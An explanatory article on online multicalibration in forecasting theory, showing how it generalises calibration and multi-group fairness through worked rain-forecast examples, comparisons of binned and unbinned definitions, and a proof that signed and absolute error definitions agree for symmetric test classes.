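# Online multicalibration and how it generalises calibration and multi-group fairness

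## What does it mean for a sequence of forecasts to be calibrated?

Online multicalibration is a standard in forecasting theory and machine learning theory for judging forecasts made one after another, such as a daily chance of rain or a risk score for each new patient. Roughly, a forecaster meets the standard if the errors nearly cancel over the whole record and within each of many overlapping parts of it, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. It generalises calibration and a fairness condition for predictions about many groups at once. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can approach calibration against any sequence of outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and co-authors proposed the fairness condition in 2018.

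A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain, on 70 percent of the days when they forecast a 70 percent chance, and so on for every probability they use.

### The rounds of online forecasting

"Online" has nothing to do with the internet here. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, the word comes from the study of algorithms that must decide before all of their input has arrived. A forecaster in this position works in rounds, numbered $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$, and each round has three steps:

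1. The forecaster sees a context $x_t$, for example the place or a patient's record.
2. The forecaster announces a forecast $p_t$, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The outcome $y_t$ appears: 1 if the event happened (it rained), 0 if it did not.

The forecaster may use everything from earlier rounds when choosing the next forecast. Some authors drop the first step, in which the forecaster sees a context. For example, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) uses a game with forecasts and outcomes but no contexts, which plain calibration does not take into account.

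A statistician would normally add an assumption at this point, say that the days are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The online theory mostly does without one. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, allows the data to come from anywhere, including from an adversary, an imagined opponent who picks the outcomes to make the forecaster look bad. Dai and Fishelson's adversary knows all past forecasts and outcomes and has to fix today's outcome without seeing today's forecast. (Authors differ on how much the adversary may know, and this matters a good deal for Foster and Vohra's result.)

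Assuming an adversary is useful even when nothing is working against the forecaster, because a guarantee against the worst possible sequence also covers every milder one, such as those produced by a drifting climate or by patients who change their habits because of earlier forecasts. However, such a guarantee concerns the record and not the future. The tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) illustrates this with a basketball player's free throws. Anyone can compute the player's past success rate, but using it to predict the next throw requires the separate assumption that the process stays stable, which no statistic of the past throws can establish.

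### Residuals, and why their total is not enough

The residual of a round is the outcome minus the forecast, $y_t - p_t$. A forecast of 0.6 leaves a residual of $+0.4$ if it rains and $-0.6$ if it stays dry. The residual is positive when the forecast was too low and negative when it was too high.

The most obvious check is to add up all the residuals and ask for a total near zero. This is far too easy to pass. Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster who says 0 on the first day and afterwards just repeats the previous day's outcome, so 1 after a wet day and 0 after a dry one. Nearly everything in the sum cancels:

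$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t - p_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} y_t = y_T .$$

The total is never more than 1, however long the record. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, this forecaster still passes even though it is as wrong as possible every day, giving a 100% chance of rain for each dry day and a 0% chance for each wet one.

### Calibration, forecast value by forecast value

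Calibration blocks this trick by sorting the rounds according to the forecast before adding anything up. A record is perfectly calibrated if, for every number $v$ that the forecaster used,

$$\sum_{t:\,p_t = v} (y_t - p_t) = 0 .$$

This is the rain rule above in other symbols. If the forecaster said $v$ on $n$ days and it rained on $k$ of them, the sum is $k - nv$, which is zero exactly when $k/n = v$. For the forecaster who copies yesterday's weather, it rained on every day with forecast 0 and on no day with forecast 1, so neither sum is close to zero.

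Real records are never perfect, so one needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the total residual for each forecast value, drops the sign, and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{v}\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t = v}(y_t - p_t)\Bigr| .$$

The ECE sums the absolute values of the totals, because otherwise an excess at one forecast value could cancel a shortfall at another. Over an even number $T$ of alternating days, the copying forecaster has totals of $+T/2$ and $-T/2$, so its ECE is $T$, the worst possible score.

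*Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) treats calibration as a minimum requirement for reading forecasts as probabilities. Its example is a forecaster who predicts a 50 percent chance of rain on a set of days, only 10 percent of which turn out rainy. It is hard to say in what sense that 50 percent was a probability of rain. Over 100 such days, the total residual is $10 - 50 = -40$, which adds 40 to the ECE.

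Machine learning papers usually report the same quantity per round. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), for example, weights the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency by the share of samples concerned. This equals the formula above divided by $T$, so an ECE of 0.02 in such a paper is a cumulative ECE of $0.02\,T$ here. Some authors square the gaps before averaging. Roth proves that the squared version $K_2$ and the absolute version $K_1$, both per round, satisfy $K_2 \le K_1 \le \sqrt{K_2}$, so if one tends to zero, the other does too.

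### Bins

Sorting by exact forecast value makes the ECE sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, consider a record with equally many wet and dry days and a forecast of 1/2 every day, which has an ECE of zero. If each day's forecast shifts by a different amount, too small for any user to notice, every day has its own forecast value and the residuals of about $+1/2$ and $-1/2$ no longer cancel. Over 1,000 days, the ECE rises from 0 to about 500.

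A common fix is to sort forecasts into bins. Roth divides the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ intervals of width $1/m$ and treats all forecasts in one interval alike. The inner sum of the ECE then runs over the days whose forecast fell in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{binned}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t \in B_i}(y_t - p_t)\Bigr| .$$

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can hide residuals of opposite sign, because they cancel within a bin. Suppose that bins have width 0.2, so that forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 share one. It rains on eight of ten days with forecast 0.6 (a total of $+2$) and on five of ten days with forecast 0.7 (a total of $-2$). Sorting by exact value gives an ECE of 4, and sorting by bin gives 0. The binned score is perfect even though it rained more often on the days with the lower forecast. Narrower bins make such cancellation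 less likely, but they also penalise harmless differences between forecasts.

### Sublinear growth and regret

The ECE is a running total, and a long record will usually have a larger one than a short record. The sensible question is how fast it grows. A quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average per round tends to zero:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ECE}(T)}{T} \to 0 \quad\text{as } T \to \infty .$$

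An error of $\sqrt{T}$ is sublinear. It is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. An error of $T/10$ is not sublinear, since it stays at 0.1 per round.

Calibration can't require a total residual of zero, because chance alone makes the residual deviate from zero. Someone who correctly forecasts 1/2 for every toss of a fair coin will still have a total residual of order $\sqrt{T}$, as Ji and Gu note. For 10,000 tosses, the typical deviation is about 50. Requiring sublinear growth allows for these chance deviations while ruling out persistent errors.

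The same yardstick applies to regret, the other basic measure in online learning. Here the learner picks an action $a_t$ each round (it may simply be a forecast) and pays a loss $\ell(a_t, y_t)$, for example the squared difference $(y_t - a_t)^2$. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action, which one can only identify afterwards. The best fixed action is the one that leaves the largest gap, so the formula takes a maximum over all fixed actions $a$:

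$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \max_{a}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell(a_t, y_t) - \ell(a, y_t)\bigr] .$$

A no-regret learner keeps its regret sublinear. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) recommends regret because it still makes sense when the data are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is much the same reason that calibration theorists favour adversarial settings. But Perdomo and Recht stress that forecasts with sublinear regret are only as good as the baseline. A no-regret learner can still do badly if no fixed action does well.

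### Ten days on the coast and in the hills

The following example shows what both measures miss. A forecaster issues ten forecasts, five for a place on the coast and five for a place in the hills, and gives a 0.6 probability of rain each time. It rains on four of the five coastal days and two of the five hill days.

| Context | Days | Forecast | Wet days | Wet days implied by the forecast | Total residual |
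|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Hills | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| All | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

On the coast, four residuals of $+0.4$ and one of $-0.6$ add up to $+1$. In the hills, two of $+0.4$ and three of $-0.6$ add up to $-1$. The forecaster used only one number, so the ECE has only one term, $|1 - 1| = 0$. The record is perfectly calibrated because the forecast was always 0.6 and it rained on six days out of ten.

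Regret does not help either. With squared loss, the forecaster's total is $6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36 = 2.4$. The best fixed forecast in hindsight is the overall frequency of rain, which is also 0.6, so the regret is zero. But a forecaster who said 0.8 on the coast and 0.4 in the hills would have had a loss of only 2.0. That record would also be perfectly calibrated, so both records would have an ECE of zero.

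Ten days of real data would be too few to conclude much. If the chance of rain were truly 0.6 in both places, four wet days out of five in one and two out of five in the other would be unremarkable. But more data need not expose the error. If the same proportions held for 1,000 days, the totals would be $+100$ on the coast and $-100$ in the hills, when luck would typically account for about 11 in each. Both totals grow in size by 0.1 per round, yet the ECE over the full 1,000 days is still zero.

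Calibration is a weak requirement because it averages over everything except the forecast. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which it rains every day for the first half of the record and never again. A forecaster who says 100 percent throughout the first half and 0 percent throughout the second is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50 percent every day. This averaging can do harm in medicine. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. These patients are a small fraction of the data, so errors in their forecasts barely change the overall score. Roth's algorithm for calibrated forecasting, which begins each round with the instruction to observe the context "(and ignore it!)",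 shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without using any information that distinguishes one case from another.

Finer bins or a better way of sorting the forecasts would not fix this. To test calibration, we multiply each residual by a weight that depends on the forecast and check that the sum is small. For exact calibration, the weight is 1 on the days with forecast $v$ and 0 on all others. Ji and Gu study a less strict version, smooth calibration, in which the weight may change only gradually with the forecast, so that tiny changes to the forecasts have little effect on the sum. But every forecast in the ten-day record is 0.6, so any weight that depends only on the forecast is the same on all ten days. The weighted sum is then zero because the residuals sum to zero.

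A weight that depends on the context does better. If the coastal days have weight 1 and the hill days have weight 0, the sum is $+1$. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) defines online multicalibration with such weights, called test functions, which may depend on both the context and the forecast. Testing the residuals against more functions remedies the weakness of calibration.

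## What exactly does online multicalibration require?

Online multicalibration requires a forecaster to keep a weighted total of the residuals small for every test function in a class $H$. In Farina and Perdomo's definition, the forecasts and outcomes can be numbers or vectors, and the forecaster may randomise.

### The definition

Forecasts and outcomes come from the same set $\mathcal{Y}$, which must be compact and convex. A compact set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. A convex set contains every average of its points, so it includes a forecast of 0.6 even if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1. For rain, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the interval from 0 to 1.

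The rounds run as before, except that after seeing the context $x_t$, the forecaster announces a probability distribution $D_t$ over forecasts $p$ in $\mathcal{Y}$ instead of a single forecast. Nature, the usual name for whatever produces the data, selects the context and then reveals the outcome $y_t$.

A forecaster who does not want to randomise can put all the probability on one number. Randomising helps because an adversary who can foresee the exact forecast can make some tests impossible to pass. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) lets Nature's choice of outcome depend on the past, the context and $D_t$, but not on the private draw of the forecast from $D_t$.

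A test function $h$ takes a context and a forecast and returns a weight. The forecaster's error on $h$ is the weighted total of the residuals, averaged over the forecaster's own randomisation:

$$\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D_t}\bigl[\,h(x_t, p)\cdot(y_t - p)\,\bigr] .$$

An algorithm guarantees online multicalibration with respect to $H$ if this error grows sublinearly for every $h$ in $H$, whatever contexts and outcomes Nature chooses. The multicalibration error of the whole class is $\sup_{h \in H} \mathrm{MCErr}_T(h)$, the largest of these errors, or their least upper bound if an infinite class has no largest. One can compute the error of any record, even one of ten days, but no single record can establish the guarantee, because it is a property of the forecasting algorithm.

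When the test $h$ depends on the forecast, we can't in general replace the distribution $D_t$ by its mean when computing the expectation. Suppose that $D_t$ gives probability 1/2 each to the forecasts 0.4 and 0.6, that it rains, and that $h$ is 1 for forecasts above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The forecast 0.4 contributes nothing and the forecast 0.6 contributes $\tfrac12 \times 0.4$, so the round adds 0.2 to the error. With $D_t$ replaced by its mean of 0.5, the round would add 0. If $h$ depends only on the context, it comes out of the expectation and only the mean forecast matters.

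A total computed from only the forecasts actually drawn will be slightly different. The gap stays modest because Nature cannot react to the draws. For a test with values 0 and 1, an inequality that Farina and Perdomo use in one of their proofs implies that, with 95 percent probability, the gap is at most about 275 over 10,000 rounds, or less than 0.03 per round.

### Three outcomes instead of two

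When outcomes are vectors, the residual is also a vector, and the test function returns a vector of the same length. The dot in the formula is then an inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a day can be dry, rainy or snowy. The standard way to write such an outcome is a vector with a 1 for what happened and 0 elsewhere, so a rainy day is $y = (0, 1, 0)$. The forecast is a vector of three probabilities, say $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. If it rains, the residual is

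$$y - p = (-0.5,\; 0.7,\; -0.2) .$$

Different test vectors turn this residual into different numbers:

| Test vector (dry, rain, snow) | What it weights | Inner product with the residual |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | Rain | 0.7 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Any precipitation | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 4) | Hours of railway delay, if rain causes one and snow four | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Everything equally | 0 |

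In the railway's row, the expected delay under the forecast was $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.1$ hours and the actual delay was 1 hour, so the difference is $-0.1$. In general, if $h$ lists a value for each outcome, the inner product is the actual value minus the expected value under the forecast. The last row is always zero because the entries of the outcome and of the forecast each sum to 1, so this test gives no information when the outcomes are categories.

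The test vector can also change with the context and the forecast. For instance, it can differ between the hills and the coast if snow delays trains more in the hills. The outcomes can be quantities such as rainfall and wind speed, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, instead of categories.

### The ten days again

In the ten-day record, the forecaster said 0.6 every day. It rained on four of the five days on the coast and two of the five in the hills. The next table compares this forecaster with one who said 0.8 on the coast and 0.4 in the hills, and with one who exaggerated the difference, saying 0.9 and 0.3. None of them randomised, so we can drop the expectation.

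| Test function | 0.6 everywhere | 0.8 coast, 0.4 hills | 0.9 coast, 0.3 hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on the coast, 0 in the hills | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 on the coast, −1 in the hills | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| The forecast $p$ itself | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

For the first forecaster, the coast test gives $+1$, an error that the calibration test does not detect. The coast-minus-hills test gives $+1 - (-1) = +2$, because its weights give the two opposite errors the same sign. Weighting by the forecast gives $0$, because the forecast never varied and the errors cancel.

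The second forecaster's residuals cancel within each place, so every entry is zero, and so is the error on any other function of the place and the forecast. But multicalibration is always relative to a class of tests, and the forecasts can still have large errors on tests outside that class. For example, if the context also included the wind direction, and it rained on the coast only when the wind came from the sea, a test that used the wind could give a large total.

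The third forecaster's totals are negative. Under the definition as written, a negative total counts against a forecaster only if $H$ also contains the same test with its sign reversed.

### In what sense are the residuals "uncorrelated"?

Farina and Perdomo describe a multicalibrated forecaster's expected errors as "uncorrelated with any function in the class". This is the right intuition, but it isn't quite the textbook meaning of the word. Two quantities are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero, and covariance measures each quantity from its own average. Write $a_t$ for the weight $h(x_t, p_t)$, $r_t$ for the residual and bars for averages over the record. Without randomisation, the covariance over the record is

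$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t r_t \;-\; \bar a\,\bar r .$$

The multicalibration error divided by $T$ is only the first term, an uncentred product, so it can differ from the covariance. Suppose it rains on 80 percent of days and someone forecasts 0.5 every day. The average residual is 0.3, so the error on the test that always equals 1 is 0.3 per round. The covariance is zero because the test is constant, so the residuals are uncorrelated with the test in the textbook sense even though the forecasts are far too low.

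The gap closes if the predictions also pass the constant tests $h = 1$ and $h = -1$, which together force the average residual $\bar r$ towards zero. If weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, the term $\bar a\,\bar r$ is no larger than $\bar r$ in size, so it vanishes too, and the uncentred product and the covariance agree in the limit. Vector outcomes need such a pair of constant tests for each coordinate. Many papers assume that the class contains the constant function, including *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023).

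Residuals that are uncorrelated with the place can still depend on it. The forecaster who said 0.8 and 0.4 has residuals of $0.2$ or $-0.8$ on the coast and $0.6$ or $-0.4$ in the hills. Knowing the place tells you which two residuals are possible, but not whether the forecasts there were too high or too low on average.

### What kind of class can H be?

The error formula is linear in $h$, and much of what one needs to know about test classes follows from that.

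Multiplying a test by 10 multiplies its error by 10. The coast test gave $+1$ in the ten-day record, so a test with weight 10 on the coast gives $+10$, although the forecasts are no worse. Garg and colleagues point out that if a class contains all multiples of its members, as the class of all linear functions does, any nonzero error on a function $f$ can be scaled up without bound, so the supremum is infinite. They therefore measure the error only over functions whose square stays below some limit $B$. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), which deals with predictors trained on a fixed dataset, calls the notion "ill-posed" without such a limit and imposes one on the average squared size of $h$. An error figure means little without the limit, because an error of 100 with weights up to 1 is the same performance as an error of 1,000 with weights up to 10.

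Online multicalibration can still be achievable for some unbounded classes, because the definition requires sublinear error only for each $h$ separately. Farina and Perdomo describe an algorithm for certain infinite families of functions whose error on $h$ is at most the size of $h$ times a quantity that typically grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Each function then has sublinear error, even though no single bound holds for the whole family.

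Linearity also gives the forecaster some tests for free. Take a mixture of two tests, $\lambda h_1 + (1-\lambda) h_2$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Its error is the same mixture of the two errors:

$$\mathrm{MCErr}_T(\lambda h_1 + (1-\lambda)h_2) = \lambda\,\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h_2) .$$

The error on a mixture of two tests can't exceed the larger of their two errors, so a forecaster who passes every test in $H$ also passes every test in its convex hull, the set of all such mixtures. For example, half the coast test plus half the constant test weights coastal days by 1 and hill days by 1/2. The forecaster who always said 0.6 has an error of $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$ on this mixture. Even two different tests have infinitely many mixtures, so a forecaster who passes a finite list of different tests also passes infinitely many others.

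Subtracting one test from another can produce a larger error than either test has. The coast test has an error of $+1$ and the hills test has an error of $-1$, so their difference has an error of 2. The difference lies outside the convex hull because one of its coefficients is negative.

Adding tests to $H$ can never lower the supremum, so a larger class is a stronger demand. But no forecaster can pass every bounded test. Suppose that the context includes the date, so that no context ever repeats, and that the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin. For any forecast $p$, the residual has size $1 - p$ if the coin lands heads and $p$ if it lands tails, which averages 1/2. Once the outcomes are known, one can define a test that is $+1$ on the dates with a positive residual and $-1$ on the others. This test is bounded and depends only on the context. Its error is the sum of the sizes of all the residuals,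 which is about $T/2$ even if the forecaster correctly predicts 1/2 for every toss.

So $H$ must exclude some functions, and it must be chosen before the first round. Critics may still wait for the outcomes before they pick a function from $H$, because the supremum covers all its members. The class can also be very rich: one of Farina and Perdomo's examples consists of all polynomials in the context and forecast up to a given degree, with a limit on the size of the coefficients. They also mention a relaxation that lets the test change between rounds as long as the total change over the record is limited. A critic who flips the weight's sign to match each coin toss changes the test on about half of all rounds, far more than this relaxation allows.

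### Binned definitions

Many papers use "multicalibration" for something slightly different. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, start from a collection $G$ of groups. Each group is a function $g(x, p)$ with values between 0 and 1, so a round can belong to a group partly, and membership may depend on the forecast. They weight each residual by $g$, compute the expected calibration error (ECE) within each group, and take the worst group's figure as the error:

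$$\max_{g \in G}\; \sum_{v}\,\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t = v} g(x_t, p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)\Bigr| .$$

The name "binned" comes from versions that group forecasts into bins rather than by exact value. Farina and Perdomo's form is unbinned because it adds up all the rounds for each test without grouping them first.

The binned and unbinned errors differ when a forecaster makes opposite mistakes at different forecast values. For example, on five days on the coast, the forecast is 0.6 and it rains on four, for a total residual of $+1$. On another five days there, the forecast is 0.8 and it rains on three, for a total of $-1$. The unbinned error is $1 - 1 = 0$ if the coast test is the only member of $H$, while the binned error is $1 + 1 = 2$ if the coast is the only group in $G$.

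This makes the binned definition stronger for the same list of groups. But $H$ can also contain tests that depend on the forecast. If we add a function that is $+1$ on coastal days with forecast 0.6 and $-1$ on coastal days with forecast 0.8, the unbinned error is also 2. The choice of $H$ therefore determines how finely the unbinned form distinguishes between forecasts, whereas the binned form always distinguishes between all of them.

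The binned definitions also differ in how they combine the forecast values. Garg and colleagues complain that authors have called all of them "multicalibration", and give them separate names. In the ten coastal days above, the average residual is $+0.2$ at one forecast value and $-0.2$ at the other, and each value is forecast in half of the rounds. Here are their measures for those days, per round.

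| Measure | How it combines the forecast values | Error per round |
|---|---|---|
| Unbinned, coast test only | Adds the totals with their signs | 0 |
| $L_1$ | Averages the sizes | 0.2 |
| $L_2$ | Averages the squares | 0.04 |
| $L_\infty$ | Takes the largest contribution of any one value | 0.1 |

The $L_1$ measure is Collina and colleagues' error divided by the number of rounds. Each of Garg and colleagues' measures also has a stricter "swap" version, in which the worst group may differ from one forecast value to the next. Suppose the only groups are the coast, with a total of $+1$ at forecast 0.6 and 0 at forecast 0.8, and the hills, with 0 and $+1$. Before dividing by the number of rounds, the ordinary $L_1$ error is 1, since each group has an error at only one value. The swap version adds the coast's error at 0.6 to the hills' error at 0.8, giving 2.

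The two forms also treat the forecaster's randomisation differently. For the binned form, Collina and colleagues compute the error from the forecasts actually drawn, then average it over the randomisation. The unbinned definition averages within each round before computing the error, so luck in the draws doesn't affect it. The order matters for the binned form because it uses absolute values. Chance variation that raises a total in one run and lowers it in another cancels when the totals are averaged, but if absolute values are taken first, it adds to the error in both runs.

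The difference between the binned and unbinned errors becomes large when outcomes are vectors. A grid that divides each coordinate into steps of 1/10 has 11 points in one dimension and $11^{10}$, about 26 billion, in ten. Hardly any cell would ever contain two forecasts, so residuals would have little chance to cancel. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) extends the binned group error to vectors of dimension $d$ and gives its best achievable worst-case growth as $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $d = 3$ and a million rounds, that is about 63,000. For a finite class of bounded tests, the unbinned error can stay at the order of $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000, in any dimension. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms. Farina and Perdomo therefore prefer the unbinned form, which they find strong enough for most uses of multicalibration.

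### Separating the context from the forecast

A test function $h(x, p)$ determines both which cases to look at and how to treat the different forecasts among them. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) separates these roles by using tests of the form $c(x)\,w(p)$, where $c$ depends only on the context and $w$ only on the forecast. The paper considers a fixed population rather than a sequence of rounds, so it requires that, for every $c$ and $w$, the population average of $c(x)\,w(p)\,(y - p)$ lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is small.

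With the context functions fixed, the choice of forecast weights gives a ladder of standards, from weak to strong:

| Standard | Forecast weights $w(p)$, for binary outcomes |
|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Only the constant 1 |
| Degree-$k$ multicalibration | The powers $1, p, \dots, p^{k-1}$ |
| Smooth multicalibration | All functions with values from 0 to 1 that change no faster than $p$ does |
| Full multicalibration | For each short interval of forecasts, 1 inside and 0 outside |

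Multiaccuracy requires only that the residuals roughly cancel within each group, without weighting them by the forecast values. It is the same as degree 1. Each further degree adds a power of $p$ to the weights, which makes the requirement stricter.

Degree 2 already detects errors that multiaccuracy misses. Suppose that the only context function is the constant 1, so we don't check the places separately. The forecaster who said 0.9 on the coast and 0.3 in the hills passes multiaccuracy because the two errors cancel. But this forecaster's total on the weight $w(p) = p$ was $-0.3$, so degree 2 detects the exaggeration. Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that if a predictor passes degree 2 exactly, its forecasts vary no more within any group than the true probabilities do. The forecaster who said 0.6 every day still passes degree 2 unless we add the coast as a context function.

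The steps from smooth to full multicalibration are harder to compare, because full multicalibration limits the error in each interval separately, and many small errors can add up. Gopalan and colleagues show that, with intervals of width $\delta$, full multicalibration with error $\alpha\delta - \delta^2$ guarantees smooth multicalibration with error $\alpha$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the error in each interval must be at most $0.005 - 0.0025 = 0.0025$, which is a fortieth of $\alpha$.

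Some test functions depend on the context and the forecast together and can't be written as a product $c(x)\,w(p)$. Collina and colleagues use a setting in which the context is itself a number, the true chance of rain, and one of their groups consists of the rounds on which the forecast exceeds the context by at least some margin, say 0.05. A forecast of 0.4 is in this group when the context is 0.3 but not when it is 0.6, while a forecast of 0.7 is in it both times. A product that is zero for context 0.6 and forecast 0.4 must have $c(0.6) = 0$ or $w(0.4) = 0$, so it is also zero for one of the combinations that belong to the group. Farina and Perdomo's definition covers such tests because $h$ can be any function of the context and the forecast. Some tests that aren't products can still be written as sums of products. The weight $p - x$, for instance, is the difference between the products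 $1 \cdot p$ and $x \cdot 1$, so by linearity its error is the difference between theirs.

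## When does a definition without absolute values recover one with them?

Farina and Perdomo's definition limits the error on each test from above but not from below, so a total of −1,000 passes as easily as a total of 0. Many other definitions use absolute values, including the definition of multiaccuracy in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026), which tests the residuals only with functions of the context. The paper treats each function as an observer trying to tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated from the forecasts. The absolute value makes sense there because reversing the verdicts of a reliably wrong observer makes them reliably right.

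The signed and absolute versions agree if the test class is symmetric, meaning that it contains $-h$ whenever it contains $h$.

### The proof

The error is linear in the test, so reversing the sign of a test reverses the sign of its error: $\mathrm{MCErr}_T(-h) = -\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h)$. The absolute value of a number $a$ is the larger of $a$ and $-a$, and therefore

$$|\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h)| = \max\{\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h),\ \mathrm{MCErr}_T(-h)\} .$$

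If $H$ is symmetric, both numbers on the right are errors of tests in $H$, so neither exceeds the supremum of the signed errors. The supremum of the absolute errors can't exceed it either. The opposite inequality holds for any class, because no number is larger than its own absolute value. Hence

$$\sup_{h \in H} \mathrm{MCErr}_T(h) = \sup_{h \in H} |\mathrm{MCErr}_T(h)| .$$

If $H$ is not symmetric, we can add the missing negations. The signed version for this larger class is the same as the absolute version for $H$, so the signed definition can express every requirement that the absolute one can.

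A symmetric class also gives the same supremum if the sign of the residuals is reversed. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses this reversed sign, subtracting the outcome from the forecast. If the class is not symmetric, the choice of sign can determine whether forecasts that are too low or forecasts that are too high count as errors.

### What passes without symmetry

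Suppose that the only test is $h = 1$ and the forecaster always predicts 1, a 100% chance of rain. The residual is 0 on a wet day and −1 on a dry one, so the total error over a year with 300 dry days is −300. Without absolute values, the forecaster passes, even though its prediction was as wrong as possible on every dry day.

Adding groups to the class doesn't help. This forecaster's residuals are never positive, so any test with nonnegative weights gives a total of zero or less. This includes every group defined as a function with values between 0 and 1. The test $h = -1$ does detect the problem, with an error of $+300$.

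The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the ten-day record. If the hills test is the only member of $H$, the forecaster who always said 0.6 has an error of $-1$, which looks like a pass, but the negated test gives an error of $+1$.

A class can give some protection in both directions without being fully symmetric. Take the coast test, the hills test and the constant $-1$, and suppose that each of the three errors is at most $\varepsilon$. The coast and hills tests add up to the constant 1, whose error is at least $-\varepsilon$, so

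$$\mathrm{MCErr}_T(\text{coast}) = \mathrm{MCErr}_T(1) - \mathrm{MCErr}_T(\text{hills}) \ge -\varepsilon - \varepsilon = -2\varepsilon .$$

The hills error is at least $-2\varepsilon$ for the same reason. One negative test therefore gives a lower bound on the error in both groups, though the bound is looser by a factor of 2.

When the outcomes are categories, no negative test is necessary. For example, the errors on the separate tests for dry, rainy and snowy weather sum to zero, so if none exceeds $\varepsilon$, none can be below $-2\varepsilon$.

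### What symmetry costs

Adding the negations to a class of $n$ tests at most doubles its size. For a finite class in which each test contributes at most 1 in absolute value per round, Farina and Perdomo give an error bound of order $\sqrt{T \log n}$ over $T$ rounds. Adding the negations changes this to $\sqrt{T \log(2n)}$. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the bound rises about 5 percent, from 263 to 276.

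Adding negated tests causes the largest relative increase when the class has a single test. For $n = 1$ the formula gives 0, which is correct for $h = 1$ because always forecasting 1 never produces a positive total. Adding $-1$ to the class raises the value to $\sqrt{T \log 2}$, about 83 over 10,000 rounds.

If a class is too large to list, an algorithm may have to rely on a search routine that takes weighted cases and returns the function with the largest weighted sum. Okoroafor (2026) observes in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that two calls to this routine are enough to search the symmetric version of the class. The algorithm calls it once with the original weights and once with their signs reversed, then keeps the better result.

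Some classes are already symmetric. Farina and Perdomo's class of polynomials is one, because it bounds a norm of the coefficients, and $-h$ has the same norm as $h$. The set of all functions with values between −1 and 1 is another. Okoroafor's tests take the value $+1$ inside a group and $-1$ outside it, so negating a group's test gives the test for its complement. The class of tests is therefore symmetric if the collection of groups contains the complement of each group.

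These $\pm1$ tests measure something slightly different from tests with values 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the $\pm1$ test is $2g - 1$, so its error is twice the error on $g$, minus the error on the constant 1. That is why, in the ten-day record, the coast-minus-hills test gave 2 and the coast test gave 1. Okoroafor notes that the two conventions agree up to a factor of 3 if the class also contains the constant test 1.

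### Reasons to keep the signs

Farina and Perdomo leave absolute values out of the definition, even though symmetry is easy to add, because the signed form "allows for finer-grained results". Some uses of forecasts need protection in only one direction. For instance, the proofs that multicalibrated forecasts give low regret or low loss need only an upper bound on the error for certain tests.

A dam operator might similarly worry only about forecasts that are too low in the storm season. The operator could use a two-member class containing a storm-season test, which detects these low forecasts, and the constant $-1$, which stops the forecaster from passing by always predicting 1. This class is deliberately asymmetric, and an absolute-value definition could not express it.

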